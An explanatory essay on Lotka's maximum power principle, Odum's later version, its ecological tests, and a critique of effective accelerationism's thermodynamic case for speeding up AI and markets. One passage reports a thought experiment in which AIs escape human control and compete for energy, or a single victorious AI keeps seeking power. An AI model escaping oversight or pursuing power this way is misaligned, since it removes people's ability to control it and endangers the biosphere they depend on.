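# Lotka's maximum power principle and e/acc's thermodynamic case for acceleration

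## Lotka's 1922 argument that selection raises the flow of energy

In 1922 Alfred Lotka argued that natural selection tends to raise the flow of energy through living things, as far as their circumstances allow. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, wants AI and markets to grow as fast as possible. Its supporters make a related argument that physics favours civilizations that capture ever more energy, so people should speed up this growth. Whether biology supports that argument depends on what Lotka showed and the conditions he attached.

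Lotka (1880–1949) trained as a chemist and worked in industry, at the US Patent Office and as an editor before joining Johns Hopkins University in 1922. Biologists know him mostly for the Lotka–Volterra equations, a model of how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together. His two short papers on energy and evolution appeared back to back in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1922.

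### Energy that can still do work

The petrol in a car's tank holds available energy, which is energy that can still do work, such as pushing the car up a hill. ("Free energy" and "exergy" are closely related technical terms.) Power is energy captured or converted per unit of time. An engine that burns a litre of petrol in half an hour releases roughly 32 million joules in 1,800 seconds, or about 18 kilowatts. Efficiency is the share of the energy taken in that ends up as useful work, so if a quarter of the petrol's energy reaches the wheels, the car is 25% efficient. The other three quarters leave as heat through the radiator and the exhaust, and this loss of available energy as heat is called dissipation.

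When the car brakes to a stop, the last quarter of the energy turns into heat too. By the first law of thermodynamics, no energy has been destroyed, but the heat is now spread too thinly through the road and the air to power the drive home. Entropy measures how spread out energy and matter are, and by the second law, the total entropy of an isolated system never falls.

A growing tree can become more orderly without breaking that law because it is not an isolated system. Whitfield (2007) explains in *Survival of the Likeliest?* that organisms keep their internal order by exporting entropy. They take in energy in one form and radiate it out in a more spread-out form. So they need a steady supply of available energy, and they can run short of it.

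The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had already applied this idea to evolution. In an 1886 passage quoted by Hall and McWhirter (2023) in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, he argued that animals compete for what becomes usable as energy passes from the hot sun to the cold earth. He denied that they struggle for raw materials, because air, water and soil are plentiful, or for energy as such, because any warm body contains it.

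### From a larger share to a larger total

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, the first of his two 1922 papers, Lotka took Boltzmann's remark as a premise and added natural selection. He argued that if organisms compete for available energy, the advantage goes to those best at capturing it and using it in ways that help preserve the species. An animal that caught twice as much food but spent all the extra energy on activity that didn't help preserve its species would gain no advantage.

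At first, such an advantage only diverts energy from competitors. For example, two grasses on a hillside might each capture 50 units of sunlight a day. If one evolves better leaves and captures 70, leaving 30 for its rival, the total is still 100.

The total rises when an organism captures energy that was going unused. Suppose a third plant can live on the bare rock between the grasses and capture 20 units of sunlight that had only been warming the stone. It multiplies without taking energy from the grasses, and the hillside's total rises to 120 units. Lotka claimed that whenever such organisms arise, natural selection will preserve and increase them. This increases the energy flux, his term for the available energy that the living system absorbs and dissipates per unit of time.

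He saw two ways for this to happen. One is to add living mass, drawing in suitable matter that no organism had yet used; other things equal, he reasoned, the flux is proportional to the mass. The other matters when the mass cannot grow, and consists in moving the same matter through the cycle of life and death more quickly. In symbols that Lotka did not use in the paper:

energy flux = M × k × e

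Here M is the mass of living matter, k is the number of times it turns over each year, and e is the available energy each unit of mass carries per turn. Raising either M or k raises the flux. Lotka used the image of a wheel, which one can enlarge or make "spin faster".

Lotka's example of the faster wheel is American farming. By his figures, the United States produced about 1.37 × 10^14 kilocalories of food a year, enough for about 105 million people, whom he counted as 88 million adults consuming 4,270 kilocalories a day each. These figures are consistent with each other and amount to a rate of about 18 gigawatts. If farmers doubled the speed at which crops grow and took two harvests a year instead of one, the average quantity of crop standing in the fields would not change, but the land could feed twice as many people. Once the population had grown to match, the energy flux through people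 and crops together would also have doubled, to about 36 gigawatts. Lotka called the illustration rather extreme, but it clearly separates the two routes because k doubles while M stays the same.

Three years later Lotka, in *Elements of Physical Biology*, a book of 1925, put a similar case into algebra. Let N₁ be the number of a food species and N₂ the number of the species that eats it. The food species has a birth rate b and loses a fraction p of its number each year to other causes, while each eater kills a fraction q. Births balance deaths when b = p + qN₂, so

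N₂ = (b − p) / q

If each eater needs f victims a year, then fN₂ = qN₁N₂, and N₁ = f/q. Now let the eaters cultivate their food, so that each of them adds an amount a to its birth rate. The same balance gives

N₂ = (b − p) / (q − a)

while N₁ is still f/q. The standing stock of food has not changed, and the eaters have multiplied by q/(q − a). If a is half of q, their number doubles, just as in the crop example. But as a approaches q the formula heads for infinity, which no real population does. The equations contain no term for sunlight or soil, and hold only while there is enough of both to spare.

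The same book also shows where a cycle can gain speed. Suppose a fixed mass M circulates through three stages, and matter leaves each stage at a rate proportional to the amount there, with constants g₁, g₂ and g₃. The amount going round per unit of time is then M / (1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + 1/g₃), and the slowest stage contributes the largest term to the sum. If matter spends one month in each of two stages and ten months in the third, a full turn takes twelve months. Halving the time in the longest stage saves five months, compared with two weeks for either of the others. Lotka called such a slow stage a "bottle neck", a term he borrowed from efficiency engineers.

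Lotka had people in mind from the start. In an earlier publication he had observed that humans, the most successful competitors, seem to have enlarged the wheel and sped it up, and had asked whether they were unconsciously fulfilling a law of nature. In the 1922 paper he concluded that this was now probable, and that the quantity in question has the dimensions of power. In his 1925 book he stressed that tastes, desires, pleasures and pains guide people's choices, and that hardly anyone acts with the growth of the species in mind. By his calculation, pursuing pleasure produces the fastest growth only if the pleasure people get from each thing is proportional to its contribution to growth.

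### The conditions

Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to maximize the energy flux through a system, "so far as compatible with the constraints" on it. People who cite the principle usually leave out that condition. His reservations take up much of the five-page paper and change what it establishes.

The plainest condition is that some energy, and in some cases some matter, must remain untapped. Lotka repeated this proviso at each step. Once plants covered the whole imaginary hillside and caught all the light they could use, a newcomer could grow only by taking light from its neighbours. Selection would then divert energy from one plant to another without raising the total flow.

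Lotka also did not assume that his law of selection was a law of evolution, because selection can only act on types that have already appeared. A simple chemical reaction has few possible products, so there is little to select from. Lotka knew of no such limit for organisms, and he thought it "at least a priori probable" that types able to enlarge the flux would eventually appear. If they do, the law of selection is also a law of evolution. He acknowledged that this conclusion was conditional, and attributed the uncertainty to ignorance of how variation arises.

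Lotka showed that selection will favour organisms that increase the total energy flow by tapping a new source, but he did not discuss whether it will also weed out organisms that do well for themselves while shrinking the total. Goats that strip a hillside bare may out-breed gentler grazers for years, while leaving less plant cover to catch the sun. Hall and McWhirter find Lotka ambiguous on whether selection works on species or on whole systems, and note that modern biologists usually treat such system-wide trends as the combined effect of selection on individuals. On that view, competition often raises the total flow as a by-product, but is not guaranteed to do so.

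### Ostwald and Johnstone

Two other scientists had published principles that resembled Lotka's. One of them, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, held that of all possible energy transformations, the one that occurs is the one that transforms the most energy in a given time. Lotka acknowledged an outward resemblance but wrote that Ostwald's principle rested on entirely different grounds, did not hold in general, and had no clear application to living systems. A parked car illustrates the difference. Its petrol could burn in air and release a great deal of energy very quickly, but it does not. Lotka made no claim about matter in general, because his mechanism needs organisms that compete and multiply.

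Lotka had already drafted the paper when James Johnstone's *The Mechanism of Life* reached him, so he answered it in an addendum. Johnstone had concluded nearly the opposite, that life slows the increase of entropy. This is most plausible for plants, which store sunlight that would otherwise turn directly into heat. Johnstone thought it was also true of animals, because selection should weed out wasteful activity.

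Lotka found Johnstone's argument "not wholly convincing". When the first animals appeared in a world of plants, they must have sped up dissipation, because they began burning the energy the plants had stored. Even if animals have since evolved to dissipate less, they still dissipate a great deal compared with plants. Johnstone would have to show that the coupled system of plants and animals, not just animals, had evolved towards less dissipation.

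In the paper's most useful passage, Lotka then explains how both men could be right. Where the supply of available energy is limited, the most economical organism wins. Where the supply can expand, economy still helps, but it is only one way to gain an advantage. Eventually two equally economical groups will presumably compete, and the one better at tapping new sources will win. Hall and McWhirter paraphrase this as saying that, when energy is abundant, the advantage goes to whichever organism maximizes the dissipative flux. That claim is stronger than Lotka's. In his version, organisms win by reaching energy that others cannot while wasting no more of it than their rivals do, not by dissipating it, and the total flux rises as a result.

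According to *The Entropy of Entropy* (2023), Lotka's papers deal with flows of energy and tend to ignore the formation of entropy, but Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, holds that Lotka meant available energy throughout. The addendum supports Sciubba's reading, since the whole quarrel with Johnstone is about how fast available energy degrades, although Lotka calculated no entropies.

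Lotka offered his paper as preliminary, and closed by admitting that he had not worked out what "compatible with the constraints" means and that the phrase needed further investigation. Unless someone lists the constraints beforehand, no observation could count against the principle. If a forest captures only a small share of the light that falls on it, a defender can always reply that the constraints allowed no more. In *Elements of Physical Biology*, Lotka himself criticized loose versions of Le Chatelier's principle, the rule in chemistry that a system in equilibrium shifts so as to oppose a disturbance. He cited the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, who argued that the wording was so vague that people could fit it to each case after the fact, and so never tested whether it could predict anything. The same complaint applies to a maximum under unspecified constraints.

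### Selection as a physical principle

In the companion paper, *Natural Selection as a Physical Principle*, Lotka considered what kind of law this would be. He started from a limit of thermodynamics, writing in a sentence quoted by Hall and McWhirter that the first and second laws are "insufficient to determine the course of events in a physical system". They rule out some events but leave open which of the others will occur. Natural selection, Lotka wrote, can yield information that the two laws are "not competent to furnish".

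In the car example, the first law means that the energy in the petrol cannot disappear, and the second means that the heat lost to the road will not turn back into fuel. Both laws hold whether the car sits in the garage all year, is driven to the seaside, or catches fire, so predicting which will happen also requires knowing something about the driver.

Lotka's 1925 book illustrates the point with chess. The rules restrict which moves a player may make, but restrictions alone can't produce a game. Two players could make legal moves at random, or never touch a piece, without breaking any rule about how pieces move. Their actual moves depend on a positive principle, each player's effort to force checkmate. In the biological contest, thermodynamics supplies the restrictions, and Lotka proposed selection as the principle that determines what happens within them.

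In *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, a recent introduction to the first paper for a Santa Fe Institute collection, Bettencourt writes that Lotka's idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". This is hard to accept, since Lotka brought in selection as an additional principle in the companion paper because the laws of physics then known were not enough to yield the result. Besides physics, the deduction needs a population of things that vary, compete for energy and leave more of their own kind when they succeed, along with a supply of energy that is not yet exhausted. Living organisms clearly meet the first requirement, but whether the second is met varies from place to place. The ecologist Howard Odum later extended the idea to storms, stars and economies, where it is much less obvious what would correspond to reproduction, and he changed the quantity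 from Lotka's total flux to useful power.

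## Odum's maximum power principle and its tests, 1955 to 2026

The ecologist Howard Odum (1924–2002) wondered why plants still use sunlight so inefficiently after billions of years of selection. *A Reappraisal of the Principle of Maximum Power* (Gianinetti, 2026) gives rough figures of 100 joules of sunlight for each joule of gross plant production and 1,000 for each joule of wood. In "Time's Speed Regulator" (1955), Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton argued that plants stay inefficient because a process has to slow down to become very efficient, and slow processes lose to faster competitors.

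### Why useful power peaks in between

Odum and Pinkerton started from Atwood's machine, a rope over a pulley with a basket at each end. A falling basket of rocks pulls up a lighter basket of coal. If the two weights are nearly equal, almost all the rocks' energy goes into lifting coal, but the coal rises very slowly. If the coal basket is nearly empty, it rises fast but delivers almost no coal, and most of the energy turns into heat when the rocks hit the ground.

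Let r be the weight of the coal divided by the weight of the rocks. Both baskets travel the same distance, so r is also the share of the rocks' energy that ends up in the raised coal, which is the efficiency. Now suppose that drag holds the baskets to a steady speed proportional to the difference in weight, 1 − r. Power is weight times speed, so if the rocks weigh 1 unit:

energy supplied per unit of time = 1 − r

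useful power = r(1 − r)

heat per unit of time = (1 − r)²

| Efficiency r | Energy supplied | Useful power | Heat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The slope of r(1 − r) is 1 − 2r, which is zero at r = 0.5, so useful power peaks when the rocks weigh twice as much as the coal. The machine delivers the same useful power at 10% efficiency as at 90%, but at 10% it uses nine times as much energy and gives off 81 times as much heat.

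Odum and Pinkerton concluded that a system working at maximum power should reach about half the efficiency it would have if it ran infinitely slowly. The general trade-off is standard physics. A diagram in Physics Today (1984) shows falling water turning a paddle wheel to lift a weight, which can convert all the available energy into work only if it has unlimited time. The figure of 50%, however, comes from the assumptions about drag and leaks, and changes with them:

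- Without drag, the baskets would keep accelerating. For a fixed weight of rocks starting from rest, average useful power over the lift then peaks at an efficiency of about 62%.
- As Hall and McWhirter, in *Energy and Evolution*, note, efficiency equals the ratio of the weights only if nothing leaks. If a leak wastes a steady 0.1 on the table's scale, the machine still delivers most at r = 0.5, but it draws 0.6 to deliver 0.25, an efficiency of 42%.
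- In a textbook model of a heat engine, where heat takes time to flow in and out, an engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin could reach 50% if it ran infinitely slowly. It produces the most power at 29%.

Gianinetti finds no universal relationship between efficiency and power. A 50% rule also doesn't explain the efficiency of plants by itself. Odum cautioned that the rule applies to one process at a time. Seven processes in a row, each 50% efficient, would pass on less than 1% of the energy, but applying this to plants would require evidence that a leaf works that way.

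### From a trade-off to a "fourth law"

In the 1955 paper, Odum and Pinkerton also postulated more broadly that, under the appropriate conditions, "maximum power output is the criterion for the survival of ...", living and non-living. Odum later called this the maximum power principle. In his fuller statement, the systems that prevail carry loads "adjusted to operate at the peak of the power efficiency curve", and as they organize themselves they reinforce the pathways that achieve this. He replaced Lotka's total energy flux with useful power, the power that goes into growth, reproduction and maintenance.

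Reinforcement works through feedback. A tree turns sugar into leaves, and the leaves catch more light. Odum saw similar feedback in hurricanes, whose winds evaporate more of the warm seawater that fuels them. This feedback explains how a single storm can grow, but a storm does not pass on its design to later storms, so it is hard to see how selection could tune storms to peak power.

In the 1970s Odum decided that joules of different kinds are not equivalent, because some take more energy to make. He introduced emergy, the available energy of one kind, usually sunlight, used directly and indirectly to make a product. By the figures above, a joule of wood has an emergy of about 1,000 solar joules. He called emergy flow per unit of time "empower" and restated his principle as the maximum empower principle.

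Analysts who used emergy proposed the restated principle as a fourth law of thermodynamics, as Sciubba recounts in *What did Lotka really say*. *Thermoeconomics* describes two other candidates for a fourth law. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen held that material entropy in a closed system such as human society must eventually reach a maximum, and the biologist Stuart Kauffman suspects that the biosphere tends to become more diverse and complex.

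Odum's principle, like Lotka's, applies only where there is competition, unlike the accepted laws of thermodynamics. It also requires a standard for what counts as useful, and it concerns rates, which classical thermodynamics does not describe. Gianinetti, who defends the principle, describes it as a regularity of living things rather than a property of energy, and as still more a hypothesis than an established law.

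### What the tests found

According to Hall and McWhirter, Odum never really tested the principle and sometimes remarked that direct tests were extremely difficult if not impossible. Gianinetti agrees that very few studies have tested it directly, and considers one by the ecologist John DeLong the best.

In a 2008 paper in *Oikos*, DeLong reanalysed three classic sets of experiments in which two species of protists, single-celled organisms, competed for food in the same culture. He estimated each species' metabolic power, the rate at which it processed energy, when it grew alone. If the principle is right, the species with more power should drive out the other. Wherever one species won, it was the one with the higher estimated power. In some experiments the two species coexisted, and together they had more power than either had alone. DeLong suggested that they might be eating slightly different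 food, or that one might be living partly on what the other released.

This is real support for a modest claim, since the estimates came from each species alone and the outcomes from the two together. Gianinetti points out that in protists, high metabolic power mostly means fast reproduction, so the result shows little more than that the faster breeder wins. In one pair of species, the winner in one study lost in another, perhaps because the food differed. A species with lower power could presumably still win by poisoning its rival with an antibiotic. Larger communities are even harder to predict, since many bacteria that coexist in natural communities fail to coexist when biologists grow them in pairs.

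Under a rival rule, the R∗ rule, the winner is the species that can survive on the lowest level of the scarce resource. Suppose a fast-feeding species needs 10 milligrams of food per litre to hold its numbers steady, and a slower one needs only 4. As the slower species multiplies, it eats the food down to 4 milligrams and the fast feeder starves, even if the fast feeder takes in more energy when food is plentiful. Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in *The R∗ rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, report that the R∗ rule has impressive empirical support, nearly all of it from microbes, and that in simple models it beats the rule that the species with the highest energy intake wins. A strong test of Odum's principle would use pairs of species for which the two rules predict different winners.

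The evidence from whole ecosystems is weaker. Nancy Harris, Charles Hall and Ariel Lugo measured photosynthesis and respiration at different elevations in Puerto Rico's Luquillo forest. They expected photosynthesis to be highest at sea level, but they also expected the heat there to make respiration highest. Near the top, clouds reduced photosynthesis. As they had predicted, the difference between the two, which they took as useful power, was largest at an intermediate elevation of around 800 metres. Hall and McWhirter count this as evidence that the principle guides the evolution of forests. The measurements do show a trade-off with a peak in the middle, but the trees at 800 metres aren't outcompeting those at sea level, so the study provides little evidence about selection.

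Li and colleagues modelled three single-species plantations in South China from 1985 to 2007. As they expected, efficiency peaked early and empower peaked later. Gianinetti objects that almost any crop would show a similar pattern as it grew. In *Energy and Evolution*, Hall and McWhirter list ten ecosystem studies of the principle, at least six of which are modelling exercises.

### One currency for a whole ecosystem

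In 1993, Månsson and McGlade argued that data and models contradict the principle on many scales, so it cannot be a general principle of ecological evolution. They also doubted that anyone can define a single measure of available work for an ecosystem, because energy there takes many forms and does many jobs. A single measure would hide differences such as the one between a joule of nectar, which attracts bees to a flower, and a joule of bark, which does not.

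Energy may not be the scarce resource. In the sunlit surface of the open ocean, light is abundant but nitrogen and phosphorus run short. Gianinetti describes how photosynthetic marine bacteria evolved faster metabolisms to scavenge those nutrients, and now excrete carbon compounds they cannot use. Other bacteria feed on these compounds and recycle the nutrients, so total biomass rises. Gianinetti sees this as a case of species and ecosystem gaining power together. It also supports the critics, because energy alone does not explain why the bacteria discard so much of it.

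*Toward a more holistic ecology, and science* (1993) defends Odum, rejecting the verdict that his use of energy concepts is "wholly discredited". It concedes that he may not have carried over every refinement of microscopic thermodynamics, but questions whether ecology needs them. In *Energy-Systems Concepts and Self-Organization* (1995), Odum replied that his critics had misrepresented him, and that studying parts and mechanisms is only half of basic science. That is a fair defence of studying whole systems, but finding out whether a whole system is maximizing something still requires adding up its parts.

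Odum used emergy to add up different kinds of energy. Sciubba regrets that emergy analysts adopted Lotka's principle, since Lotka was concerned with available energy. Emergy measures the energy used to make a thing, while available energy measures the work the thing can do now. If a sickly tree needs twice as much sunlight as a healthy one to grow the same log, its log has twice the emergy but burns no hotter. Odum's answer, as Gianinetti reports it, was that selection keeps only those products whose effects justify the energy used to make them. If so, emergy would track usefulness in systems that have been through long selection. But this assumes that selection has already produced the result the principle is supposed to establish. Hall and McWhirter add that nobody has settled how far back in time to count the energy used.

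Another criticism is that the principle is a truism. In its simple form, it says that systems that use energy faster to grow will grow faster, and Gianinetti accepts that this is true by definition. To say more, an ecologist has to name the rival systems beforehand and predict which will win, and this is often impossible outside the laboratory.

Gianinetti proposes comparing only systems that could live in the same place, and using the energy stored in useful biomass as an approximate measure of power. Researchers can estimate that energy by weighing the biomass, since dry plant tissue holds about 16 to 20 kilojoules per gram. But power is a rate, and a large stock of energy doesn't imply a high rate. An old forest can hold an enormous stock of wood while adding almost none. Gianinetti argues that the stock reflects the forest's power over the centuries that built it and helps the forest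 capture more energy.

The principle's definition is a bigger difficulty. In Gianinetti's version, the dominant system is the one that uses available energy fastest while "outcompeting alternative biosystems". Grass grows faster than trees, and both intercept most of the available light, but trees eventually win by shading the grass. Trees therefore fit the principle if growth includes winning the competition, and are a counterexample if it doesn't. Gianinetti acknowledges that the principle still needs a clear definition of "useful" and quantitative predictions that could fail.

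### Plenty and scarcity

Gianinetti defends the principle, as do Hall and McWhirter, by building on Lotka's point that economical use of energy wins when energy is limited. They add that fast growth wins, even if it is wasteful, when energy is plentiful and competition is weak. Odum and Pinkerton had already written in 1955 that higher efficiency is best where raw materials are limited.

The efficiency that maximizes power output depends on the energy supply, as the machine with the baskets shows. Suppose it can get no more than 0.2 units of energy per unit of time. At 50% efficiency it could use 0.5, but it gets only 0.2 and delivers 0.1. At 80% it uses exactly 0.2 and delivers 0.16, the new maximum. At 90% it runs too slowly to use the whole supply and delivers 0.09. Anyone who measures the supply first can therefore make a testable prediction of the best efficiency.

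Odum applied the same reasoning to succession, the change in plants and animals after land is cleared. Fast-growing weeds cover an abandoned field first, because catching unused light matters most at that stage. Once little light goes unused, a diverse community with a better division of labour replaces them.

Odum also applied the principle to countries. In the 1960s, when fossil fuels were abundant, he thought the United States should keep competing to use them, because societies that didn't hold back would overtake those that did. Many people, including his own graduate students, wanted less industry and pollution. In *A Prosperous Way Down*, a book from late in his life, he argued that once fossil fuels dwindle, selection will favour societies that produce things more efficiently. Hall and McWhirter report that he wanted to shift effort from luxury consumption and "blind competition"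 to education, birth control and low-energy infrastructure.

So the same principle led Odum to recommend growth in one period and restraint in another. His advice is consistent, but it depends on an accurate forecast of energy supply. The forecast that efficient societies will win is also less certain than it looks, because a country could instead use its last cheap oil to seize its neighbour's wells and raise its own useful power for a while.

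### Storing energy and dissipating it

Odum's principle is easy to confuse with the maximum entropy production principle, which claims that driven systems settle where they produce entropy fastest. The two principles predict different settings for the machine with the baskets. Its heat output, (1 − r)², is greatest when the coal basket is empty, but its useful power is then zero.

Gianinetti uses forests to argue that evolution is not directed toward producing entropy. Apart from any work it does on its surroundings, a forest either stores the available energy it takes in or loses it as heat. If it takes in 100 units and stores 5 as wood, it dissipates 95. A forest that dissipated energy as fast as possible would store nothing, so there would be no wood or any life.

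That counts against the idea that living things dissipate as fast as they can at every moment. It is less decisive over longer periods, since wood holds up leaves that catch more light, and a forest that stores energy now may dissipate more later. Hall and McWhirter point out that supporters of maximum entropy production mean an average over time. They think the two principles describe different aspects of one process, and Odum also thought they coincided where the products of power help generate more power. Sciubba accepts a link between Lotka's principle and maximum entropy production only under strict extra conditions.

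Gianinetti does agree with Hall and McWhirter that selection acts on the useful energy by which an organism survives and reproduces, and that the entropy it produces is a side effect. Hall and McWhirter compare the opposite view to thinking that vapour trails push planes forward. For the planet as a whole, Gianinetti accepts that the atmosphere and biosphere together appear to follow maximum entropy production. This is mostly due to winds and heat transport, and living things add only a little.

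### When a species undercuts its ecosystem

A locust swarm can turn vegetation into locusts very quickly, but it starves once it has stripped the land. Gianinetti takes this as a general pattern. If a species B depends on an ecosystem A, then B's power is a function of A's condition, B = f(A), with dB/dA > 0, so damage to A eventually reduces B. Gianinetti argues that over evolutionary time this feedback brings species back into balance with their ecosystems, so that both maximize power.

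The first step is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone, since greedy locusts can out-breed restrained ones. Gianinetti also relies on competition between whole ecosystems, as when forest replaces grassland. This competition can favour ecosystems that keep their grazers in check, but ecosystems don't produce offspring that inherit their design, so the selection is much looser than selection among organisms. The formula also doesn't specify a timescale, so a species could do very well for a long time before overconsumption harms it.

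Humans are Gianinetti's main example. Tools, language and culture let people find new sources of energy much faster than other species could evolve in response, and fossil fuels then loosened the remaining limits. Land plants now hold about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly half of what they could hold without human land use. Livestock make up 63% of the mass of land mammals, people 35% and wild animals 2%. Gianinetti expects the limits to return, because fossil fuels will run down and farming still depends on soil, water and pollinators. Abundant fusion power could postpone this, but would not stop people from taking over the remaining wild land.

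Hall and McWhirter treat much the same history as evidence for the principle. They cite the growth in the power of machines, from about 0.05 horsepower for a man pushing a lever to 1.5 million for a nuclear power plant in 1970. Gianinetti calls humanity's overshoot a violation of the principle at the scale of the biosphere. The conclusions differ because Hall and McWhirter chose to assess useful power in human society, while Gianinetti chose stable biomass on the whole planet. Because the principle can be used to classify the Industrial Revolution as either a success or a failure, it provides no basis for deciding whether that revolution should continue.

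Gianinetti also applies the argument to AI. While AI remains a human tool, energy use should keep rising, because people want more energy and AI needs a great deal of it. If AIs escaped human control, competition would push them and humans to maximize power and further damage the biosphere. A single AI that had defeated all its rivals would probably still seek power, but it could do so slowly and efficiently. It might live on a steady supply of sunlight and leave large areas wild, if only to learn from them. Gianinetti offers this as a thought experiment, and such an AI might just as well choose otherwise. But the reasoning fits the 1955 trade-off between speed and efficiency, since wasting energy for the sake of speed helps mainly when a competitor might get to the energy first.

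## The e/acc argument from thermodynamics and the physics behind it

Gianinetti feared that competition would push AIs to capture ever more energy at the biosphere's expense. The founders of effective accelerationism expect a similar drive for energy, and they welcome it. The best known of them, Guillaume Verdon, is a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware based on thermodynamics. He posted about e/acc as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* revealed his identity in December 2023. In July 2022 he and a pseudonymous co-founder, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which makes the movement's case from physics in a list of short points.

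### From thermodynamics to markets

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter rearranges itself to capture available energy and turn it into entropy. Physics makes futures with more of this exponentially likelier.
2. Evolution is a special case, because more copies of an organism use more available energy.
3. Intelligence is a faster version of the same process. It lets organisms spot patterns that lead them to resources.
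4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilization, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
5. Variety speeds up adaptation, and central control suppresses variety.
6. People should therefore accelerate the process, let markets find uses for new technology, and spread intelligence beyond Earth and beyond biological bodies.

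Verdon and bayeslord credit the physics to Jeremy England, who proposed dissipative adaptation while at MIT. His idea is that matter continually supplied with energy from an outside source can drift towards arrangements that absorbed and dissipated a lot of work as they formed. Verdon credited England again in his December 2023 interview with Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Lex Fridman Podcast). Verdon and bayeslord name neither Lotka nor Odum, so e/acc's argument resembles the maximum power principle but does not cite it as a source.

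Lotka added natural selection to thermodynamics because the laws of thermodynamics alone could not determine what would happen, but Verdon and bayeslord expect natural selection to follow from thermodynamics.

### Energy, entropy and "utility"

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* changes its measure of success. It first describes matter as succeeding by capturing available energy and producing entropy. It later describes companies as succeeding by being useful to civilization, and civilizations as turning available energy into "utility at grander and grander scales".

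Two systems can be equal on some of these measures and differ on others. Suppose two towns each collect 100 megawatt-hours of solar energy a day. One runs hospitals and workshops, and the other heats a row of bare wires in the desert. Both capture the same energy and produce about the same entropy, but only the first gets anything useful from it.

Lotka's argument covers only one of these measures, the capture of energy, and only under the conditions he attached. Odum's useful power is closer to "utility", but a locust swarm can have plenty of it without benefiting anyone else.

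### Fisher's theorem

For the claim that variety speeds up adaptation, Verdon and bayeslord cite a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the simplest case, several types of organism each multiply at a fixed rate. Types that grow faster than average gain a larger share of the population, so the average growth rate rises:

rate of increase of the average growth rate = variance of the growth rates

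If half the population grows at 1% a year and half at 3%, the average growth rate is 2% and rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. If the halves grow at 0% and 4%, the average is still 2%, but it rises four times as fast.

This calculation assumes that each type copies itself faithfully and that its growth rate does not depend on what the others do. Fisher's full theorem also covers sexually reproducing species, but it counts only variation that offspring reliably inherit, and only the part of the change that selection causes directly. It leaves out harmful mutations and changes in the environment, including those the organisms cause. A population's average fitness can therefore fall even though the theorem holds.

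Companies don't inherit their methods as reliably as bacteria inherit genes, and they often affect one another's growth. A factory that saves money by polluting a river may outgrow its rivals while making businesses downstream less profitable. Selection also reduces variety. In the example, the 3% growers eventually take over and the variance falls to zero. A competition authority that blocks a merger may preserve variety that an unregulated market would have lost.

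Verdon and bayeslord also argue that society is too chaotic, and information about it too poor, for regulators to steer it well. That is a serious argument against some kinds of planning, but it doesn't depend on Fisher's theorem or thermodynamics.

### What Crooks's relation compares

The physics in the first step comes from a relation that Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. Suppose a system follows some path and releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T. Then

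probability of the path / probability of its reversal = exp(Q / kT)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, and each probability assumes that the system is already at the start of that path. At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10^-21 joules. A molecule that releases 10 kT as it snaps into a new shape is about 22,000 times more likely to do this than to follow the same path back from the new shape. For a book that releases about a joule as it slides to a halt on a table, the ratio is e to the power of roughly 2 × 10^20, so nobody sees a resting book draw heat from the table and slide back.

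Marsland and England (2017), in *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems*, apply the same reasoning to a dividing bacterium. One cell can become two in twenty minutes, but the estimated chance of two cells turning back into one in that time is e to the power of −10^11. To make division that hard to reverse, the cell must produce entropy of at least 10^11 times k, about ten times as much as it needs to offset the extra order inside it. So living things have to dissipate energy to grow reliably.

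Crooks's relation compares the probability of a path with that of its reversal. But Verdon was comparing different futures when he told Lex Fridman that arrangements of matter that are better at acquiring available energy and dissipating heat are "exponentially more likely". *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) explains that a path can be more likely than its reversal without being more likely than other paths from the same starting point.

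For example, suppose a molecule changes into shape B with probability 0.9 and changes back with probability 0.3. By Crooks's relation, the change releases about 1.1 kT of heat. Suppose the molecule can also change into shape C with probability 0.0001 and change back with probability 10^-12, which releases about 18 kT. The change to C releases far more heat, but it is 9,000 times less likely than the change to B.

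### England's comparison of two futures

Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, did derive a formula for comparing different futures. Suppose driven matter starts in state A and might later be in state B or state C. Each outcome gets a score:

score = equilibrium + return + dissipation − spread

The probability of B divided by the probability of C is e raised to the difference between their scores. The terms are as follows:

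- Equilibrium measures how close the matter in the outcome is to thermal equilibrium. It is zero at equilibrium and negative otherwise.
- Return is the logarithm of the chance of going back to A in the same amount of time, along the reverse of a typical path. High barriers make an outcome hard to reach and hard to leave, so they lower this term.
- Dissipation is the average work lost as heat on the way to the outcome, in multiples of kT. Work that the outcome has stored as available energy does not count.
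- Spread is a penalty for inconsistency, and it is zero if every path dissipates the same amount.

If B dissipates 5 units more than C and the other terms are equal, B is about 148 times more likely. But if the chance of returning from B is also 3,000 times smaller than from C, C is about 20 times more likely.

The penalty for inconsistency can be large. Suppose 99 out of 100 paths to an outcome dissipate 20 units and the other dissipates 5. The average is 19.85, but the formula gives so much weight to that one path that the penalty is about 10.2, which leaves 9.6. An outcome that always dissipates 12 units would score higher.

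So dissipation determines which outcome is more likely only when the other terms are equal or small. Perunov and colleagues call the idea that driven systems head towards more dissipation "too simple to be true in general". They say their formula essentially summarises what time reversibility and the conservation of energy and probability require.

It is unclear how often dissipation dominates. According to *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026), the work term can dominate in driven systems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* argues that the return term can easily outweigh it, and that nobody can estimate the return term for a complicated system. Perunov and colleagues concede much of the second point. To know the chances of return, a physicist would need the rate of every possible transition,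 and with those rates could just simulate the whole system.

### Hopping particles and copying particles

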